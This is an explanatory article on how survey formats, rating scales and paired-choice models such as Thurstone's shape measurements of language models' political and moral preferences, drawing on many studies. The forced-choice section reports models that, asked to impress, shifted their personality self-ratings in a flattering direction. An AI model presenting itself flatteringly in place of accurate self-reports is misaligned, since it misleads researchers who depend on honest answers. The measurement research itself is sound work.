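Averaging ratings treats the step from "neither" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", but the labels may not be evenly spaced. *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a seven-point scale that starts with "not at all similar" and "very dissimilar", which are hard to tell apart. The scale's midpoint is "neutral or not relevant", so a model would answer 4 both when a statement is half true of it and when the statement doesn't apply.

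Psychologists have a standard model for ratings that does not assume equal steps. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, applied it to language models. If $\eta$ is the respondent's underlying position on an item and $Y$ the rating, then

$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta - \kappa_{k-1})}}$$

Each item has its own thresholds $\kappa$, which mark the boundaries between neighbouring ratings. The thresholds must increase from one rating to the next, but they need not be evenly spaced.

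Suppose the four thresholds of a five-point scale lie at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 3. If we ignore the random part, a respondent at 0.4 answers "neither" and one at 0.6 answers "agree", although they are only 0.2 apart. A respondent at 2.9 also answers "agree", despite being 2.3 above the one at 0.6.

Unequal steps can also change which of two models looks more favourable. Suppose model A answers "agree" to two statements, and model B answers "strongly agree" to one and "disagree" to the other. If the options count as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, A averages 1 and B averages 0.5. If "strongly agree" should count as 4 instead of 2, B averages 1.5 and moves ahead. A researcher can check whether a model's lead holds for every increasing set of values by sorting each model's ratings from lowest to highest. It does only if the leading model's rating is at least as high as the other's at every position.

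Numbers avoid the ambiguity of words like "agree", but the meaning of a 7 still depends on the model. Rennard and colleagues report that their numerical scale generally produced less extreme answers than fixed categories. That comparison depends on where "agree" belongs between −10 and 10. A rating of 4 is milder than "agree" if "agree" belongs at 5, but stronger if the compass's four options are evenly spaced, which would put "agree" at about 3.3.

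### When the format changes the side

A yes or no answer leaves out detail. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tested whether asking for one also changes which side a model takes. The paper adapted 210 statements from questions put to language models in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024). The statements covered controversial topics, such as legal abortion, and uncontroversial ones, such as moving Thanksgiving to another date.

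The five models were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all at a temperature of zero. Each prompt described a survey respondent, including age, sex, ethnicity, education and political views, and told the model to answer as that person would. Lu and colleagues used about 30 profiles for each statement, though as few as eight with some models because of the cost. They used the same profiles for every answer format.

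In one format, the model rated its support from 0 to 10, while in the others it gave one of two answers. To compare the formats, Lu and colleagues counted ratings above 5 as support and ratings below 5 as opposition, and randomly assigned ratings of exactly 5 to one or the other.

| Answer format | Support | Difference from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10, cut at the midpoint | 74.5% | |
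| "Yes" for support, "No" for opposition | 60.7% | −13.8 points |
| 1 for support, 0 for opposition | 65.7% | −8.8 points |
| 0 for support, 1 for opposition | 58.7% | −15.8 points |

Compared with ratings split at the midpoint, yes-or-no answers showed a net shift of about 14 percentage points from support to opposition, so the yes-or-no format changed the overall level of support as well as discarding detail.

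The two formats with digits were controls. A bias toward the word "No" could explain the result in the second row, but not the lower support when the answers were digits. A bias toward the digit 0 would have lowered support when 0 meant opposition and raised it when 0 meant support, but average support fell in both cases. Llama was the only model whose support didn't fall when 0 meant support.

Lu and colleagues also fitted a regression that separates these influences. If $p$ is the share of support for a statement in a two-answer format and $r$ its average rating, measured from the midpoint, then

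$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta r + \theta_{\text{format}} + \theta_{\text{words}}\,T + \theta_{\text{digit}}\,O$$

$T$ marks the use of "Yes" and "No", and $O$ marks which digit means support. The estimate for the format itself was −1.02, with a 95% interval from −1.74 to −0.36. With the other two influences set to zero, a statement rated at the midpoint would get about 27% support instead of 50%. The other two estimates were not clearly different from zero, but their intervals were wide.

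Ratings of exactly 5 may explain part of the gap. About half of them counted as support, so if the models answered "No" in every such case, support would fall by half the share of ratings that were exactly 5. That share would have to be 27.6% to explain the whole 13.8-point gap.

It is harder to tell which format is misleading. The comparison assumes that a model supports a statement it rates 6, but models may rate statements too highly, and the yes-or-no answers may be more accurate. The value statements have no correct answers to check either format against, so Lu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 213 news headlines that people had already rated from negative to positive.

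The models called 39.9% of the headlines positive when they used a six-point scale and 24.6% when they chose between the neutral labels K and L. Their two-way answers were more negative than the human ratings, though the interval for that estimate nearly reached zero. Their six-point ratings showed no clear bias in either direction, so for headlines the two-way answers were probably the distorted ones.

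The models were also strongly biased toward answering "No" about the headlines. When the researchers asked whether a headline was negative, so that "No" meant positive, the models answered "No" for 59.3% of the headlines. The format changed the answers even when the labels had no meaning of their own, and when the labels were ordinary words, the choice of words had a further effect.

These results are only indirect evidence of the models' own political leanings, because the models were simulating other people throughout. A drop in support on yes-or-no questions could reflect how a model predicts a retired teacher or a young conservative would answer them. If so, it predicts poorly, because Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which people were 13% more likely to answer yes in a binary format than on a continuous scale.

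### The models' own judgments

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, made the comparison with newer models and asked for their own judgments. The study tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations, on 20 moral dilemmas about topics such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. Each dilemma offered a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping the rule.

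For the ratings, the models scored how acceptable each course was on scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with different wordings, and with high numbers sometimes meaning acceptable and sometimes unacceptable. Huang rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average for one course from the average for the other:

$$\theta = \bar a_{\text{greater good}} - \bar a_{\text{rule}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and zero means a tie. Reversing the scales keeps a tendency to write high numbers from being mistaken for approval. Across versions of the question, $\theta$ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration.

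Huang asked the model two yes-or-no questions about each course of action: whether it approved and whether it opposed. If $p_+$ is the probability of endorsing the course when "yes" endorses it, and $p_-$ is the probability when "no" endorses it, the bias is $b = p_+ - p_-$. A model that responds only to the content scores zero, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" was listed first, so it answered "no" to both questions on almost every dilemma. Huang attributes 0.70 of this bias to the word itself and 0.21 to its place in the list, but flags the figure because some planned answers were unusable. With reasoning turned on, the bias shrank by 0.70.

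Other models had a different problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08, which looks almost perfectly consistent. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, it still had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever label stood for it. Lu and colleagues had suggested correcting binary answers with a simple adjustment after some trial runs. Because current models' biases differ in kind and direction, a researcher would need a separate adjustment for each model, and probably for each reasoning setting.

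Huang's data also show where the format matters most. The probability of endorsing a course fits the curve

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where $m$ is the push from the wording and $s$ measures how gradually the model moves from "no" to "yes" as its rating rises. Suppose $m$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.2. A model with a mild stance of 0.1 endorses the course 88% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. With a stance of 0.9, it does so more than 99% and about 95% of the time. Forcing a yes or no therefore does the most damage to mild preferences, on which critics of binary scores say that it also hides the most.

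The fitted values of $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. If the wording had no effect, a model with a rated stance of 0.1 would endorse the statement 97% of the time at the lowest value of $s$ and 53% at the highest. Two models can thus report the same mild preference but answer "yes" at very different rates, although Huang cautions that even the ratings may not have the same unit in every model.

Consistency doesn't prove that the ratings are right, since every version could share an error. The ratings did track the decisions that the models wrote in their own words, with a median correlation of 0.87. That correlation shows that the two measures rank the dilemmas similarly, but not that a model is undecided when it gives a rating of zero. The dilemmas are also well-known moral ones, so current political questions could give different results.

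Yes-or-no questions work for some models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether proposed actions were wise, then reversed the question in three different wordings. Five of the models, including three Gemma models, gave consistently cautious answers, calling 19 to 36% of the actions wise and 75 to 90% unwise or a mistake. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B switched stance under all three reversed wordings. Researchers have to ask the question both ways to find out whether a model keeps the same stance.

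### Hard choices and an unused midpoint

Reversal is just as useful for testing ratings. Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, applied it to issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to legalise sex work or keep nuclear power. Each question in the HARDCHOICES dataset puts two opposing stances at the ends of a five-point scale. A model can favour either stance strongly or weakly, or choose the middle to declare indifference, but it can't support both.

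The two stances have no natural order, so Nikolaev presents them both ways round. If a model answers $r$ the first time and $r'$ after the stances swap ends, a coherent respondent's answers satisfy

$$r + r' = 6$$

For example, someone who mildly favours nuclear power might answer 4 when it is at the high end of the scale and 2 when it is at the low end. A model that answers 4 both times has favoured nuclear power once and opposed it once.

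Nikolaev found that both large and small models were often incoherent. They rarely hedged, even though every question had a middle option. On issues where they did take a stance, they agreed closely with one another.

Because the models seldom hedge and are often incoherent, a scale with a midpoint is less likely to make an unsettled model look unsettled. When Röttger and colleagues let models reply in any form in 2024, the models often argued for both sides. The models in Nikolaev's study could have expressed something similar by choosing 3, but seldom did. A single rating of 4 is therefore weak evidence even of which side a model favors. Averaging the two presentations doesn't fully solve the problem, because two answers of 4 average to the midpoint after recoding, just as two answers of 3 do. Researchers therefore have to report the disagreement between the presentations along with the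 average.

The agreement between models shows that the answers aren't all noise, since independent random errors wouldn't make different models favour the same side. The agreement could come from similar training data or similar methods of turning text predictors into chatbots.

Training affects how well a model handles a rating scale. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 1,235 opinion questions with reworded scales and reordered options. The versions trained only to predict text were very unstable and sometimes took the opposite side when the scale changed. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, cut the variance of their answers by about half. When the options were in random order, removing the letters or numbers in front of them made the tuned models even more consistent.

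### The case for two options

Some researchers prefer fewer options. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied how 12 models' compass scores changed when the models adopted or rejected a moral value, such as loyalty. It reduced the moral questionnaires to "agree" and "disagree" but kept the compass's four options.

The researchers offered only two options mainly because they just needed to know whether a model endorsed or rejected the value. They added that models often use the middle categories inconsistently, that longer lists of options may distract a model from the question, and that a middle option lets it avoid engaging with the content. They did not test these claims, and they acknowledged as a limitation that having two options may itself encourage simple answering habits.

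The main reason is sound for that experiment, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how strong a leaning is. Kandlinger and colleagues' results give some support to the claim about middle categories, mostly for models without instruction tuning. Nikolaev's results also fit the claim, except that models rarely avoided the issue by choosing the middle.

However, a model can still be inconsistent without a middle option, and its inconsistency can look larger. A model whose ratings vary between 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale moves by a fifth of the scale, but may switch between opposite answers if it has to say yes or no. Moore and colleagues noticed a similar effect when they compared models' answer probabilities with people's yes-or-no answers. They warned that the people would look less consistent than they were, because yes-or-no answers can't record small changes.

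Researchers who distrust the fine distinctions between ratings can also merge the ratings after collecting them. *Extending and Evaluating and Novel Course Reform of introductory Mechanics* (2011) describes a survey that offered physics students five options but merged them into agree, neutral and disagree for scoring, because students' "strongly agree" might not all mean the same thing. The survey kept the five options because students choose "neutral" more often when they have only three. The same procedure would suit language models, since researchers who record only agreement or disagreement can't recover the ratings later. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the merged ratings would differ from the answers models pick when they have only two options.

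### Choosing between equally attractive statements

A stronger argument for forced formats is that they make it harder to pick answers just to look good. Someone rating "I keep my promises" can agree whether or not it is true. If they must choose between that and an equally admirable statement, such as "I stay calm under pressure", they need some other basis for choosing because both answers make them look equally good.

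Li and colleagues applied this idea to six models in 2025. They had the models rate the social desirability of 120 personality statements from 1 to 10. They then put statements from different traits into groups of three, with ratings no more than two points apart. Each model ranked the statements in each group by how well they described it. On the Likert version of the test, conscientiousness and agreeableness scored almost the same, but in the rankings, conscientiousness was clearly ahead in most models.

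The rankings also looked more consistent than the Likert answers, with GPT-4o scoring 0.92 out of 1 compared with 0.73, but the two indices measure different things. The Likert index compares positively and negatively worded statements about the same trait, so a habit of agreeing with everything lowers it. The ranking index measures how often a model keeps the same order when the statements change places. It scores each pair by how often the more frequent order appears, so it can't fall below 0.5, and a model that ranked at random would score about 0.66.

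With this scoring, a model also can't get high marks on every trait, even if every statement describes it well. A first place earns one point and a last place loses one, so the points in a group of positively worded statements always add up to zero. Okada and colleagues criticise this kind of scoring because it shows a respondent's priorities but doesn't allow valid comparisons between respondents.

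The study used 30 closely matched pairs of statements and asked which statement was more accurate and by how much, on a seven-point scale. The format is called "graded forced choice", but it is a graded measure, and its scale includes a middle point. The scoring model gives each statement an underlying value and treats each answer as a measurement of the difference between the two values, which makes it possible to compare respondents.

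Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as 50 invented characters, once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. With ordinary Likert ratings, the second instruction shifted all five personality traits in the flattering direction in every model, and all 45 shifts were statistically clear. With the matched pairs, only four of the 45 were. The pairs were somewhat worse at recovering the characters' assigned personalities. Part of this loss may be due to the design, which used 30 comparisons but 60 ratings.

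This is good evidence that matched comparisons resist a model's deliberate attempts to look good. It's less clear how much difference they would make when nobody asks the model to impress, and the models were again playing characters. The benefit also seems to depend more on the matching than on the lack of a neutral answer, which critics of the Political Compass Test object to. That test presents one statement at a time, so a model can give the more acceptable answer to each.

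A political version would need pairs of policies that are equally respectable to support. Such pairs are harder to match than personality statements, because people on the left and right disagree about which policies are respectable, and Okada and colleagues warn that desirability scores may reflect the norms of a majority. Even a well-matched pair wouldn't show how strongly a model supports either policy. A model that slightly prefers cleaner air to safer streets may strongly support both or care little about either.

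## Estimating preference strength from many paired choices

A single choice between cleaner air and safer streets shows only which of the two a model ranks higher. Repeated choices across many pairs of policies can also indicate how strong its preferences are. Suppose a model picks cleaner air over safer streets 60% of the time, but over a new stadium 95% of the time. It then seems to prefer cleaner air to the stadium more strongly than to safer streets. Together, these forced choices can place all the policies on one graded scale.

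### Thurstone's law

The psychologist Louis Thurstone described the method in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He considered a single observer who repeatedly compares handwriting samples in pairs and must always call one of them better. The observer does not always choose the same sample from a given pair. Thurstone's explanation was that each sample makes a slightly different impression every time, and the observer picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment. The closer two samples are in quality, the more often the observer's choice between them changes, so the frequency of these changes shows how far apart the samples are. Thurstone mentioned opinions on disputed public issues as one use of the law.

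In today's terms this is a random utility model. Each option $i$ has a utility that varies from one choice to the next along a normal curve with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. If the variations are independent, the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i,j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$. The researcher counts how often the model chose each option, and a program searches for the means and variances that make those counts most probable. Each option's mean is its place on the scale.

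The simplest version of Thurstone's model sets every variance to 1, so the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their means, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Thurstone recommended this version only for rather coarse scaling. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits it to 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts.

| Utility gap | Probability of choosing the higher option | Reversals |
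|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | about 1 in 3 |
| 1 | 0.76 | about 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 0.92 | about 1 in 13 |
| 4 | 0.998 | about 1 in 430 |
| 6 | 0.99999 | about 1 in 90,000 |

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 3 to every mean leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a negative utility means only that a policy ranks below whatever the researcher set to zero, not that the model opposes it. The model could like or dislike every policy on the list. Including "no change to current law" as an option would provide a useful reference point.

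The scale also has no natural unit. Gaps between options are measured relative to the random variation in the model's choices, so a model whose choices hardly vary gets wide gaps everywhere, even where its preferences may be weak. Fitting a scale does not settle whether a reliable choice indicates a strong preference, which was also the problem with the constant-error model discussed earlier.

Choice rates can also misrepresent the distances between options when impressions of some options vary more than impressions of others. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) gives an example with three specimens, where impressions of the second vary more than those of the first, and impressions of the third vary most. The distance from the second to the third is 1.5 times the distance from the first to the second, but the observer prefers the higher specimen in each pair 71% of the time. A researcher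 who assumed equal variances would conclude that the two distances were the same.

### Why wide gaps need options in between

Ten answers are too few to reliably distinguish a gap of 2 from a gap of 4. The model picks the higher option all ten times in 44% of such samples when the gap is 2 and in 98% when it is 4. The formula converts any such 100% share into an infinite gap. Thurstone warned that a proportion of 0.99 is a less reliable guide to distance than one of 0.55 and should count for less. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), he wrote that the law ideally applies to an observer who judges every pair several hundred times.

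Including intermediate options makes a large gap in preference easier to estimate. Suppose five policies lie one unit apart, so the first and last are 4 units apart. If a researcher asks about those two 400 times, there is a 39% chance that no answer will be a reversal, which would leave no finite estimate of the gap. If the researcher instead asks about each of the four neighbouring pairs 100 times, about a quarter of the answers will be reversals. Adding the four estimated gaps gives the full distance with a standard error of about 0.4.

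This works only if the gaps add up. Suppose a model picks the policy it ranks lower 5% of the time, however far apart the two policies are. Each pair of neighbours would get a gap of 2.3, and the ends of the scale would be 9.3 apart. The scale would then predict almost no reversals between the first policy and the last, although the model would reverse that choice one time in 20. To catch this error, a researcher has to compare predicted and observed probabilities for pairs that are far apart. Checking only whether the scale predicts the more frequent choice would miss the error, because the scale would do so for every pair.

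### Five hundred outcomes and 23 models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the method to language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and presented them in pairs to 18 open models and five commercial ones. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They ran most prompts ten times at a temperature of 1, then swapped the order of the two outcomes and ran them again.

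With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about each one repeatedly. A program therefore started with a random selection of pairs and fitted a first scale. It then looked for new pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated means and had appeared in few comparisons, asked the model about them, and refitted the scale. This focuses the questions on near-ties, where answers vary enough to be informative.

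The main finding was that larger models had more consistent preferences. The researchers sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. Larger models also chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

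Some of this consistency may come from the choice of outcomes. Most models will choose consistently between outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid, and three outcomes that are far apart rarely form a cycle. A list of 500 similar policies would be a harder test. The scales changed little when the researchers translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors or renamed the options, but they report those checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

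The evidence is also better for the direction of preferences than for their strength. To measure how well the utilities predicted choices, Mazeika and colleagues checked only whether the predicted and observed probabilities favored the same option. A prediction of 0.55 for an option therefore counted as correct even when the model chose that option 99% of the time. High accuracy on this test means that a single ranking explains most of the choices, but the test doesn't check the estimated distances between options.

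### A map of 150 policies

For politics, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 150 proposals for the United States on subjects such as healthcare, education and immigration. One was to abolish the federal death penalty and encourage states to do the same. The fitted scale gave each model a utility for every proposal. For comparison, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B choose between the same proposals while posing as more than 30 political figures and average party members. One prompt began by telling the model that it was Joe Biden.

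They then used principal component analysis to reduce the lists to a map. The first axis is the direction along which the lists differ most, and the second is the direction at right angles to the first along which they differ most. The first axis clearly separated left from right. Most of the language models sat close together on the map, which the researchers considered consistent with earlier reports of left-leaning answers.

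Although the map looks like a political compass, the researchers point out that its axes have no meaning fixed in advance. The data determine the axes, so adding 20 more Republicans, or replacing the healthcare proposals with ones on foreign policy, could rotate the map or move its centre. On the Political Compass Test, by contrast, each answer has a set weight, and a respondent's position does not depend on who else takes the test. The map's centre normally represents the average of everyone included, not the middle of American politics. A reader can use the map to see which models resemble one another and which side they are on, but not to say that a model is "two points libertarian".

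The politicians' preferences are also only Llama's simulations, based on information up to December 2023. The simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had nearly identical preferences, with a correlation of 0.98. The least similar pair, Sanders and Donald Trump, still had a slightly positive correlation of 0.13. Some of that similarity could come from Llama's own preferences influencing both simulations. If so, the simulated politicians would be more similar to each other, and to language models, than the real ones are.

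The map uses much more information than a questionnaire score because it starts from 150 graded values per model. Two models that would both agree with a carbon tax can rank it differently against 149 other proposals.

### Retraining on a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences by training Llama 3.1 8B to choose as a citizens' assembly would. The assembly was another simulation. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens, with ages, jobs, incomes and other details taken from American census data, and each cast a vote. If $p$ is the share of citizens who chose option A, the training minimised

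$$-\,p\log P(\text{A}) - (1-p)\log P(\text{B})$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to each answer. The first term rewards probability on A and the second rewards probability on B, in proportion to the votes, so the lowest possible value comes when $P(\text{A})$ equals $p$. When four of the six citizens chose A, the model therefore learned to aim for a probability of 0.67, which makes this a way of training degree as well as direction.

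On questions held back from training, the model agreed with the majority of the simulated citizens 73.2% of the time before training and 90.6% afterwards. The researchers also report a visible reduction in its political bias on the map. The percentages again measure only direction, because a match with the majority counts the same whether the vote was 6–0 or 4–2. The training and test questions came from the same 373 outcomes, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test mostly covered new pairs of familiar outcomes.

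The result depends on what counts as balanced. The researchers simulated equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but told the Democrats not to assume far-left views and the Republicans not to assume moderate ones. That probably moved the target to the right. No real assembly took part, and the simulated citizens didn't deliberate, so the experiment shows that fitted preferences can be changed but doesn't show that the new ones represent the public.

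### Preferences without effort

Cavaillé and colleagues could check measures of the strength of people's preferences against donations and letters to senators. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for a similar check in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted Thurstone's model to choices about policies and about saving lives in different countries, religions and animal species. The resulting utilities predicted 92.1% of the policy choices held back from the fit, which was the lowest figure of the four subjects but still high.

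The researchers then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant summaries and reports on technical failures as entries in an imaginary competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, drawn from the top or bottom third of that model's scale. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome had been promised. If the utilities measured something like desire, the models should have written better entries when the promised outcome came from the top third.

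It did so 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect effort, since an explicit appeal to do well won 76.8% of comparisons. Promising something generally harmful made the work worse than promising nothing, with a win rate of 40.5%, so the models responded to some promises. But a large gap in fitted utility had no detectable effect on the quality of the writing.

This is a demanding test, because a person who strongly prefers one tax policy to another may still not write a better essay to get it. Failing the test still counts against treating the utilities as motives, but it matters less to a researcher who only wants to know which policy a model would recommend, and how reliably.

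### What does "always A" mean?

All these scales combine answers from both orders of each pair, because models sometimes give the same letter whichever policy it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues found that this happened mainly with outcomes that a model did not clearly rank. GPT-4o favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". They argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has no other way to do so. If a model always answers "A", it chooses each outcome in half of the combined answers, and the fitted scale treats the pair as a tie.

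Utilities fitted to answers from both orders predicted new choices much better across a wide range of models. In one example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. It took the money in either order when the sum was raised to $10,000, and the car in either order when the sum was lowered to $1,000. GPT-4o therefore chose by letter only when the two options were fairly close in value.

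The example is persuasive evidence that GPT-4o valued the two options similarly, but weaker evidence that it was indifferent between them. By the test in Savage's story of the bicycle bell, a truly indifferent chooser should switch to an option after it is slightly improved. The sums in this example are too far apart to show whether an extra $50 would have changed the choice. GPT-4o may have had no settled ranking of the two options, or it may have mildly preferred one but had a stronger bias toward answering "A".

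Averaging can hide a real preference when a model also favours one answer letter. In the invented cases below, a pull towards a letter adds to the log-odds of choosing it. The last two models both prefer policy X by 2 in log-odds, but one also has a pull of 4 towards "A".

| Model | Chooses X when X is A | Chooses X when X is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, with no pull | 50% | 50% | 50% |
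| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Prefers X, with a strong pull to "A" | 99.8% | 12% | 56% |
| Prefers X, with no pull | 88% | 88% | 88% |

A researcher who sees only the averages would place the third model next to the first two. Mazeika and colleagues got better predictions by averaging, but that doesn't rule this out. Averaging removes a disturbance that no set of utilities could explain, so it would improve predictions whether or not the disturbance reflects indifference.

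In real data, the order of the options can decide many choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined experiments in which language models chose between texts written by people and by models. In the median run, order decided the choice in 40% of the items. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human-written ones in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the items where it picked the same text in both orders.

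### The July 2026 objection

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, made this problem the centre of an argument against reading averages near one half as neutrality. Counterbalancing means presenting each option equally often in each position. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, about conflicts at work and between broader values, and collected 20 answers in each order. They then calculated how far a model's averages were from an even split:

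$$\text{extremity} = \text{mean of } 2\,|P - 0.5|$$

$P$ is the share of answers favouring one side of a dilemma. A model scores 1 if it always chooses the same side and 0 if its answers split evenly between the two. Researchers commonly read a low score as a lack of commitment, but it can also come from a model always choosing the same label. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. Because "B" stood for each side equally often, $P$ was 0.5 and the model looked perfectly balanced.

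Won and colleagues call a dilemma locked when most answers are the same letter in both orders. The share of locked dilemmas correlated at −0.986 with the extremity score, but they caution that much of this correlation is built in, because locked dilemmas have averages near one half almost by definition. A model that answered at random would also appear locked on about 34% of the dilemmas. Opus (61%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash (100%) were clearly above that level, but Claude Sonnet 5 (50%) was not.

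Many of the locked answers changed when researchers reached the model in a different way, which suggests that those answers did not express a settled indifference. DeepSeek's extremity rose from 0.06 to 0.63 when the researchers used its direct interface and let it reason, and its locked share fell to 22%. For Opus, moving from a subscription program to the direct interface, without reasoning in either case, raised extremity from 0.34 to 0.66. Turning reasoning on left that score almost unchanged but cut the locked share from 39% to 22%, even though Opus then reasoned on only 18% of the prompts.

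Some locked answers may still express indifference despite these results. A model may be indifferent at first and form a preference as it reasons, and Won and colleagues deny that the reasoning condition reveals its true values. But the results do show that researchers cannot identify the cause from the average. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked items with every such score. When that share is high, a researcher can use the method from the car example, improving one option in small steps to see when the model stops choosing by letter.

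A model's habit of picking a particular answer letter distorts the measured direction of its preferences less than their strength. A model that always picks the same letter averages one half, so it can't appear to favour either side. After discarding averages close to one half, Won and colleagues still found dilemmas on which models from different companies took opposite sides. Grok 3 in particular took the opposite side from several other models.

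### One ranking or several?

Thurstone's model assumes that a single ranking underlies the noisy choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open language models and four sets of 50 items. The models compared jokes, the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. The study presented every pair in both orders and four wordings, with random labels for the options.

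The test uses the stricter rule that He and Natenzon describe. If a model chooses $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$ at least half the time, then

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more often than expected by chance. They still did so when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

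The rule holds for models that give every option the same amount of random variation, but Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between options, so a single ranking can still explain some choices that break the rule. Suppose three options have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The model will choose the first over the second 92% of the time but over the third only 74% of the time, which breaks the rule even though the ranking is clear. Unequal variances cannot produce a cycle like the athlete's, however, because the model always chooses the option with the higher mean more than half the time.

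Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers mix several internally consistent rankings. They fitted such mixtures with the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to Thurstone's but uses a logistic curve. On many tasks, the mixtures predicted new comparisons better than a single ranking did, especially for the moral dilemmas and half-lives. Human answers to the moral dilemmas split in a similar way, with about 59% of the weight on a ranking that favored children and pregnant women, 26% on one that favored doctors and executives, and the rest on a third.

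Thurstone wrote that his law of comparative judgment could cover a group of judges as long as prejudices had not split the group. A language model that learned from millions of writers may resemble a split group more than a single observer. In a political survey, such a model could favour market solutions in some replies and state intervention in others, and the fitted scale would place it in the moderate middle even though none of its replies were moderate.

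Two facts limit this interpretation. First, several models also needed more than one ranking for city populations, where the differences reflect confusion rather than competing values. DeepSeek R1 14B placed Denver third in some rankings and 41st in another. Second, the newest and largest Gemma model needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the proportion of cycles fell with model size, and their largest models were far bigger than any of these seven.

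### Making an outcome better step by step

A measure of preference strength should rise when an option improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by turning 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* into seven-step ladders, ordered from the least to the most desirable version. They varied the quality or intensity of each outcome, such as the severity of a recession, rather than just a number. Twenty-nine ladders concerned American politics and policies.

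The researchers used seven-step ladders of improving outcomes and compared each step with 30 fixed statements, collecting ten answers for each order of the two options at a temperature of zero. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should choose it over the same statement at least as often. Across 16 combinations of model and setting, only 59.5% of the curves tracking this choice rate over the seven steps never fell. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, so they could generally recognise the intended order.

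| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence did not increase steadily with size across the three GPT-5.4 models, contrary to what the earlier study would suggest. Reasoning helped all three considerably and two of the other models a little, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

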